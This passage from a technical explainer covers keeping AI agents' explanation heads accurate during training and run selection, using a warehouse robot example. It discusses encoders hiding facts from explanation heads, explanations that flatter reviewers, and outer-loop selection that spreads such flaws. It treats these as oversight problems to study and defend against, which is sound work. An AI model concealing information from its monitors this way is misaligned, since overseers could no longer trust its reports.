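The old head then takes $As' + b$ as input. In the one-number example, $A$ is $-1$ and $b$ is 0. This kind of realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it in Duan's targeted test. An affine map like this one also restored the probes in all nine of Dingeto's cases. These were linear probes on language models, so a head that writes whole sentences from a robot's latent states could be harder to repair.

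Realignment also helps distinguish drift from lost information. If it restores the head's accuracy, the agent was still recording the fact in a different form. If neither realignment nor a freshly trained head works, the agent has probably stopped recording the fact. Dingeto produced this second result by training a model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions. New probes also did badly, so the information was gone.

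Engineers can prevent such losses by training the agent to keep particular facts, as with the extra loss term for people's positions, but they can't stop this training once the facts are readable. Dingeto trained small linear heads together with a language model to keep chosen words readable in its activations. Without the heads, the words became harder to read within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Occasional maintenance training was enough to keep them readable, and it used about a tenth of the computation of continuous training.

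Refitting keeps the explanations current but removes the evidence of when the encoding changed. Suppose the sign flips on Wednesday and the head refits that night. The descriptions are correct on Tuesday and Thursday, and they don't show that anything changed in between. Engineers who later investigate a change in the robot's driving would want to know that its encoder was reorganised on Wednesday, perhaps because of new training data.

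Refitting the head can also hide a loss of information. Suppose the encoder stops recording people but still records orange vests. The new head learns to write "person ahead" when it detects a vest, and its accuracy stays high as long as almost everyone wears one. If the old head had been left in place, its sudden failure could have prompted someone to investigate.

Old heads are therefore worth keeping after refitting. Engineers can save each head with the version of the agent it was fitted to, and test both old and new heads on a fixed set of recordings that includes rare cases such as visitors without vests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, similarly recommends recording at every checkpoint how each layer's representations have moved. A sudden jump in that record helps engineers narrow down which checkpoints to examine, though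 it doesn't mean that the agent has become worse.

### When the same weights act and explain

Everything so far assumes that the head has its own parameters. A language model that explains its own actions uses the same weights to choose and explain them. A stop-gradient on one activation blocks the part of the explanation gradient that passes through it, but the weights used after that activation still receive a gradient.

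A model with a single weight $w$ shows this. It computes a latent state $s = wx$, then uses the same weight again to produce both an action and an explanation, each equal to $ws$. Let $w = 1$ and $x = 1$, so both outputs are 1, and let the explanation's target be 3. With a stop-gradient on the latent state, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\,\mathrm{sg}(s) - 3\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (ws - 3)\,s = -2$$

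With a step size of 0.1, $w$ rises to 1.2 and the action changes from 1 to $1.2^2 = 1.44$. Without the stop-gradient, the slope is −4 and the action becomes 1.96. The stop-gradient halves the update to the weight, but training the explanation still changes the action.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that training a language model to explain itself also changed its behaviour, and that its explanations shifted when it learned new behaviour. Separate rewards, as in confession training, don't prevent these effects. To keep explanation training from changing the agent's actions, engineers have to separate the parameters as well as block the gradient.

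### Separate networks, frozen trunks and separate adapters

A detached head is most completely separated from the agent when it has its own network, as on the warehouse robot. The head then has to learn language separately or start from a second pretrained model, which takes more memory and computation. It also has to keep up with drift for as long as the robot trains.

Another option is a *frozen trunk*, a shared network whose parameters no longer change, with separate layers on top for actions and explanations. Dreamer 4 trains its policy this way in its last phase, and the describers of frozen language models also read fixed activations. The encoding can't drift, so the head doesn't need refitting. But the trunk can't learn anything new about the warehouse, and any further learning happens in the policy's own layers. A head that reads only the trunk can describe what the robot has detected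 but may miss how the policy's layers use that information.

*Adapters* are a compromise for large models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a frozen model. In the common method LoRA, a frozen matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Engineers can train one adapter for actions and another for explanations:

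$$W_{\text{act}} = W + B_1A_1, \qquad W_{\text{expl}} = W + B_2A_2$$

Training the explanation adapter doesn't change the robot's actions if $W$ stays frozen and that adapter is switched off whenever the robot acts. Merging both adapters into $W$ to simplify the software would let the explanation training affect the actions.

Activations still drift when adapters are used, because training the action adapter changes the activations that the model computes when it acts. An explanation adapter fitted to the old activations may therefore misread the new ones. In Duan's tests, probes failed about equally often whether an adapter stayed separate or had been merged into the weights.

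The explanation also depends on which activations the explanation adapter reads. If the program runs the camera image through the model again with only the explanation adapter switched on, the action adapter doesn't affect the new activations. Suppose the action adapter has taught the robot to pass closer to shelves. The explanation might still describe the wider route that the original model would have taken. To describe the robot's actual plan, the program has to save the activations from the pass that chose the action and give them to the explanation adapter.

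| Design | What the explanation loss changes | If the agent keeps learning | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | The head | The head needs refitting | Extra memory and computing |
| Frozen trunk | The explanation layers | The trunk's encoding stays fixed | The head may miss what the policy's own layers do |
| Separate adapters | The explanation adapter | The explanation adapter may need refitting | It must read the activations that produced the action |

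Separate networks suit the warehouse robot, but adapters make more sense for a robot whose policy is a language model, because a second full model could be too large to run on board.

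## Selection among training runs

On the selection path, explanations influence which of several trained agents a team keeps. The agents may differ in their random seeds, layer sizes or loss weights. This influence remains even when the stop-gradient is correct and no explanation can change the reward.

Suppose engineers train 20 warehouse robots with detached heads, and all 20 deliver crates equally well. Reviewers read a week of explanations from each, and the team ships the robot they rate highest. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that training produces an agent with parameters $\theta$, and $k(\theta)$ the probability that the team keeps such an agent after reading its explanations. The agent that ships then follows the distribution

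$$p(\theta \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{p(\theta)\,k(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,k(\theta')}$$

A stop-gradient keeps the explanation loss out of $p(\theta)$ but does not affect $k(\theta)$. The manager who filters episodes by their explanations applies the same kind of selection within a single run, but to trips instead of whole agents.

Teams often select among training runs without thinking of it as selection. An engineer who tries three sizes of latent state and keeps the one that gives the clearest descriptions has used explanations to choose an agent. Barker and Leonetti also chose Somniloquy's connected default by comparing runs, but they based that choice on the agent's returns.

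### Choosing a model for its explanation

The most direct evidence comes from simpler models that predict an outcome from a table of data. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) searched for accurate models that also gave a desired explanation. The explanations were SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

One study trained a standard model on each of 23 data sets and recorded which input the model relied on most. For each data set, it then used an off-the-shelf program to try other kinds of model for an hour, without taking explanations into account, and kept only those more accurate than the standard model. For about a third of the data sets, the recorded input stayed among the top three in every model kept. For roughly another third, it fell out of the top three in almost all of them, so an analyst who wanted to play down that input could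 pick one of those models.

A search that also aimed for the desired explanation was much faster. It found an acceptable model for 15 of the 23 data sets within the hour, 14 of them in under six minutes. In a longer test on 92 inputs, the search had still not succeeded on 20 after 12 hours.

The difference depended on redundancy. A model can rely on either of two inputs without losing accuracy if they carry much the same information, but not if all the inputs are independent. The credit each input receives shifts with the model's reliance on it. Warehouse robots have plenty of redundant information. One robot might recognise people by their shape and another by their orange vests. Because the two could deliver crates equally well until a visitor arrives in a grey coat, the ratings would decide which robot gets deployed.

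Sharma and colleagues present no cases of anyone doing this outside their experiments. They also calculated their explanations from the model with a fixed formula. With a learned explanation head, selection can also act on the head itself, because a run can score well when its head misses unfavorable facts.

### Copying the best learners over the worst

Selection becomes much stronger when a program repeats it throughout training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train a group of learners in parallel with different hyperparameters (settings, such as the step size, that gradient descent does not adjust). At regular intervals, the program ranks the learners. In one version, it replaces the parameters and hyperparameters of each learner in the bottom 20% with those of a random learner from the top 20%. It then changes the copied hyperparameters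 slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

With 40 learners on a set of 3D navigation and puzzle tasks, the method raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. The ranking score doesn't have to be differentiable or match the training loss. For translation models, Jaderberg and colleagues ranked learners by BLEU, the measure Barker and Leonetti used for descriptions of plans. A robotics team could therefore rank its robots by the BLEU scores of their explanations, and every copy would include the encoder and the policy.

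Suppose two of 20 robots represent nearby people in a form that their explanation heads can't decode. Reviewers who see only the text always rate these two highest. Both are among the top four robots, so about two of the first round's four copies have the same flaw. In later rounds all four copies have it, and the number of flawed robots typically rises from 2 to 4, 8, 12, 16 and then 20. After five rounds no robot reports people nearby, even though every stop-gradient has worked correctly.

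### Incentives that an outer loop can reveal

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this kind of outer loop can change what a learner does when the score stays the same. They studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive later. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

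They distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether a learner responds to it:

- An incentive is **present** if some behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is **hidden** from a learner that would not come to behave that way more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training.
- It is **revealed** to a learner that would.
- A learner **pursues** an incentive if it actually behaves that way.

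A recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. This incentive may stay hidden if the recommender learns only from the current click. An outer loop that compares recommenders over many clicks can reveal it, but the recommender may still not act on it if working out which articles drive people away is too difficult. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it.

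In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have an average of zero, so predicting zero for each minimises the current squared error. But if the learner's prediction for the first number is above 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero every time gives an average total error of 2. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy, because the gradient of the current error always pulls the prediction back towards zero.

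The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows the reward for each combination.

| Previous action | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which makes only the current reward count, so an agent that behaves as intended defects.

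Learners passed both tests almost every time under ordinary training. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to tune the step size, keeping the same errors and rewards, learners in large populations often failed, either by predicting more than 0.5 or by cooperating.

Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner that had done well by acting for the future, and the program then copied it. The prisoner's dilemma experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Shorter intervals between rankings also increased failures because they gave the outer loop more chances to act.

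The failures occurred partly because the outer loop optimizes over a longer horizon than the learner, but they also occurred when the program ranked the agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to be in the higher-reward row of the table. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one of them switches to defection. It earns 0.5, and the program copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 0.5 but the original earns −0.5, so the program replaces one defector with another and the three cooperators remain. After that, both defectors earn −0.5, and the program starts copying cooperators over them.

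Two control experiments separated these causes. In the first, an outer loop used the score-function estimator to raise the total reward over an interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. The second used an ordinary Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action. It had no outer loop but could pick up the correlation between its current and previous actions. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

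### Context swapping and the recommender

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. They train many learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and move each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so cooperating no longer raises its own rank.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With 10 agents ranked after every step, cooperation still reached about 20%.

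The researchers then used a simulated news service in which recommendations change readers' interests and how often they return. Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation. Every 10 steps, the outer loop ranked 20 small click-predicting networks by accuracy and copied the best over the worst, without tuning any hyperparameters.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and it increased the overall change in their interests. Readers' habits shift in this simulation whatever the recommender does, so the experiment measures how much population-based training adds to that shift. Recommenders trained this way caused less change than ordinary ones below an accuracy of about 60% and more above it, so a trial with weak learners could have missed the problem.

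Context swapping barely affected how fast or how far readers changed under population-based training, and it made learning worse without population-based training. The copies of the news service had diverged, so a recommender that suited the readers in one copy could be wrong for those in the next.

None of these experiments involved scoring explanations, so applying their results to explanation heads is an inference. Whenever people prefer some explanations to others, there is an incentive to produce explanations that read well. A stop-gradient keeps gradient descent from acting on that incentive, but an outer loop that ranks agents by their explanations may still act on it. If the effects of population size carry over, choosing once among three finished robots should have little effect on the explanations, while ranking hundreds of robots every hour could have a large one. Context swapping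 would probably not help, because an encoding that makes explanations look good stays with the robot when it moves to another warehouse.

### How much of the best run's score is error

Most teams choose once, from a modest number of runs. A simple model shows what to expect. Let the explanation score of a run be

$$S = A + E$$

where $A$ is how accurate its explanations really are and $E$ is flattering error, meaning anything that raises the score without making the explanations more accurate. Suppose $A$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed across runs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

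The highest of 20 standard normal draws is 1.87 on average, which is half the expected gap between the highest and the lowest, for which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a formula. The best of 20 runs therefore scores about $1.41 \times 1.87 = 2.64$ above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for dividing such a score. With averages of zero, it is

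$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The variances are equal here, so half of the 2.64 is accuracy and half is error.

| Runs compared | Best score | True accuracy | Flattering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The chosen run's explanations are 1.32 units more accurate than average, but the team will think the improvement is twice as large. The improvement is also smaller when runs differ little in real accuracy, as they might if only the random seed changed. If $A$ has a variance of 0.25, the best of 20 runs scores 2.09, of which only 0.42 is accuracy.

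A second test with fresh recordings would lower the score from 2.64 to about 1.32 if the error arose because the reviewers happened to read easy trips. If the error arose because the robot's encoder doesn't pass information about people to the explanation head, the score would stay near 2.64 however many recordings the reviewers read.

Luck alone can considerably affect a model's ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margins of error, but four other models ranked between them. The researchers also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4.

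Runs from one team usually resemble each other, so picking the best one has less effect. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected lead of the best run is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 leads by 1.87 instead of 2.64. Yang and Chen (2026) made a related calculation for leaderboards in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Picking the best of 27 versions of a model requires the same statistical correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

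The correlation has to be measured on the score used for the choice. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all test questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the averaged score that decided the ranking. A small, noisy test caused most of the variation in that average. Similarly, two robots might write nearly identical explanations on most trips but differ on the few close passes that decide their ratings.

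The model with normal distributions is optimistic about very strong selection because it implies that a higher score always means higher expected accuracy. Gao and colleagues used a large network in place of human judges and trained smaller networks to imitate its judgements. They then used the smaller networks' scores to pick the best of many answers from a language model. As the number of answers grew, up to 60,000 in one test, the large network's score for the chosen answer rose and then fell. Few teams will compare that many training runs, but an automated search over checkpoints and settings could make thousands of comparisons.

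The amount of feedback also limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that optimising a language model against learned preferences closely resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. The possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. For choosing the best of $n$, $K$ is about $\log n$ when $n$ is large. If the same rule holds for training runs, a team gains little by comparing more runs than it has judgements to tell them apart.

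### Is selection as harmful as training?

Safety researchers disagree about whether rejecting runs that fail a test is much better than training against the test. The case for selection starts from Bayes' rule. Suppose only 10% of training runs produce a robot that behaves safely around people, and reviewers have a test, based on the robots' explanations, that 90% of safe robots and 10% of unsafe ones pass. The table shows the expected results for 100 runs.

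| | Safe | Unsafe | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Runs that pass an untouched test | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Runs that pass after training against the test, at worst | 10 | 90 | 10% |

If the team discards every failing run and trains another until one passes, it needs five or six runs on average, and the robot it keeps has a 50% chance of being safe. The last row assumes that an unsafe robot needs only a small change in its parameters to pass. Training against the test would then make that change in nearly every unsafe robot, and passing would no longer be evidence of safety.

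Selecting among training runs can keep only the encoders those runs happen to produce. Suppose one run in 10,000 produces an encoder that uses information about people for driving but hides it from the head. The chance that 20 runs include such an encoder is about 0.2%. Gradient descent can move towards such an encoder in small steps if each step improves the score, so it doesn't depend on one appearing by chance.

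Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that the strength of optimisation matters more than the method. Reinforcement learning moved their language model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ selection did for a similar gain. But at the same imitation score, the methods had fairly similar true scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between imitation and true scores at first, and later reached a higher peak true score. This suggests that selection is safer mainly because teams usually do little of it.

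One objection to the 50% figure is that runs from one team tend to succeed or fail together because they share training data, methods and assumptions. Suppose a team's methods are equally likely to produce a safe robot in 20% of runs or in none. The average is still 10%, but a team that keeps going until a run passes gets a safe robot only about 35% of the time. This is because it will eventually get a false pass even if its methods never work. If ten runs fail before one passes, the chance that this one is safe falls to about 19%, since each failure is evidence that the methods are bad.

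Another objection is that developers rarely draw runs at random. They try settings similar to those that scored well, so later runs depend on the test, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. If this raises the share of unsafe robots that pass from 10% to 50%, a robot that passes has only a 17% chance of being safe. Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover candidates developed using benchmark feedback, and such feedback made the search faster in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Population-based training goes further, since it continues training from the parameters of the highest-scoring runs.

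Low base rates also limit what selection can achieve. If only 1% of runs produce safe robots, and safe robots are twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, a pass raises the chance that a robot is safe to only about 2%. Several independent tests would help, since two tests as good as the one above would raise a 10% chance to 90%. Two questionnaires about explanations from the same head wouldn't be independent, because any fact the head can't read would be missing from both sets of explanations.

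It is also hard to know that a test is 90% accurate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers cannot yet test whether a detector works on strategic deception, although some detectors may work. The warehouse team can check its test's accuracy more easily, because a simulator records how close each robot came to each person.

A different reply accepts the arithmetic but questions whether selection gives the better robot. The odds that a passing robot is safe are

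$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

Training against the test can bring the first factor down to 1, but it can also raise the second. If training on the explanations made 60% of robots safe and every robot passed, the team would do better than the 50% it gets from selection and would need only one run. This could happen if the test is hard to fool early in training and habits formed then tend to last. For example, a robot early in training might learn to keep its distance from people more easily than it learns to hide them from its explanation head.

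Selection is easiest to justify when the team produces its runs without using the test, at least some of its methods work, and an unsafe run would rarely pass by chance but could easily learn to pass. There is a stronger case for training on the test when few runs would be safe otherwise, each run is expensive, and the test measures something that is hard to fake at that stage. That case is weak for a detached head's explanations if reviewers see only the text, because the encoder can pass by leaving facts out of what it sends to the head, without any change in driving. It is better if a simulator checks every statement, but then the team could train on the simulator's records directly.

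### Keeping an explanation test in reserve

A team can get much of the benefit of selection by reserving one explanation test and using it rarely. The team chooses settings and checkpoints using other evidence, such as deliveries, dented cartons and measured distances to people. It runs the reserved test only afterward, on the robot it means to ship.

The team should fix the recordings, the questions and the pass mark before training starts. The people who run the test should tell the engineers only whether the robot passed. Detailed scores would show the engineers which changes please the reviewers, and the engineers could then optimise for those changes without meaning to. The recordings should include cases that ordinary tuning doesn't cover, such as visitors without vests. Reviewers should compare each explanation with what happened.

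Jaderberg and colleagues used a similar separation for networks that generate images. They selected networks by one measure of image quality and reported a related one, because selecting by the reported measure could have overfitted to it. The measure used for selection rose from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported one from 6.45 to 6.89, so the improvement was not limited to the measure used for selection. But the two measures were closely related and could miss the same flaws. A reserved test that uses the same head and reviewers as the routine test also has this weakness.

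Each retry makes a pass weaker evidence that a robot is safe. If every robot is unsafe but each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41% with five robots and 88% with 20. The team should therefore limit retries in advance and count every robot it tests. Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including limiting private versions and permanently publishing every score.

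The number of runs tested matters because a passing robot looks the same whether it was the only one tested or the best of 50. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers train many reasonable alternatives and see where the reported explanation falls among those the alternatives produce. If the warehouse robot's explanation record were far cleaner than that of any comparable run, that would be a reason to inspect its driving.

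The team also needs to check a test it seldom uses, or nobody will know how much to trust a pass. Engineers can build simulated robots with known faults and measure how many the test catches. One might move too close to people, and another might have an encoder that hides people from the explanation head. These robots must not become candidates for release, and the results should not guide the training of robots that are candidates.

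When a candidate fails, the safest response is to look for the cause in evidence other than its explanations. If distance records show that the robot passes too close to people, the engineers can change the reward for distance and train again. If they find no cause and try new seeds until the explanations improve, they are using the reserved test to select a run, although it was meant to check that selection.
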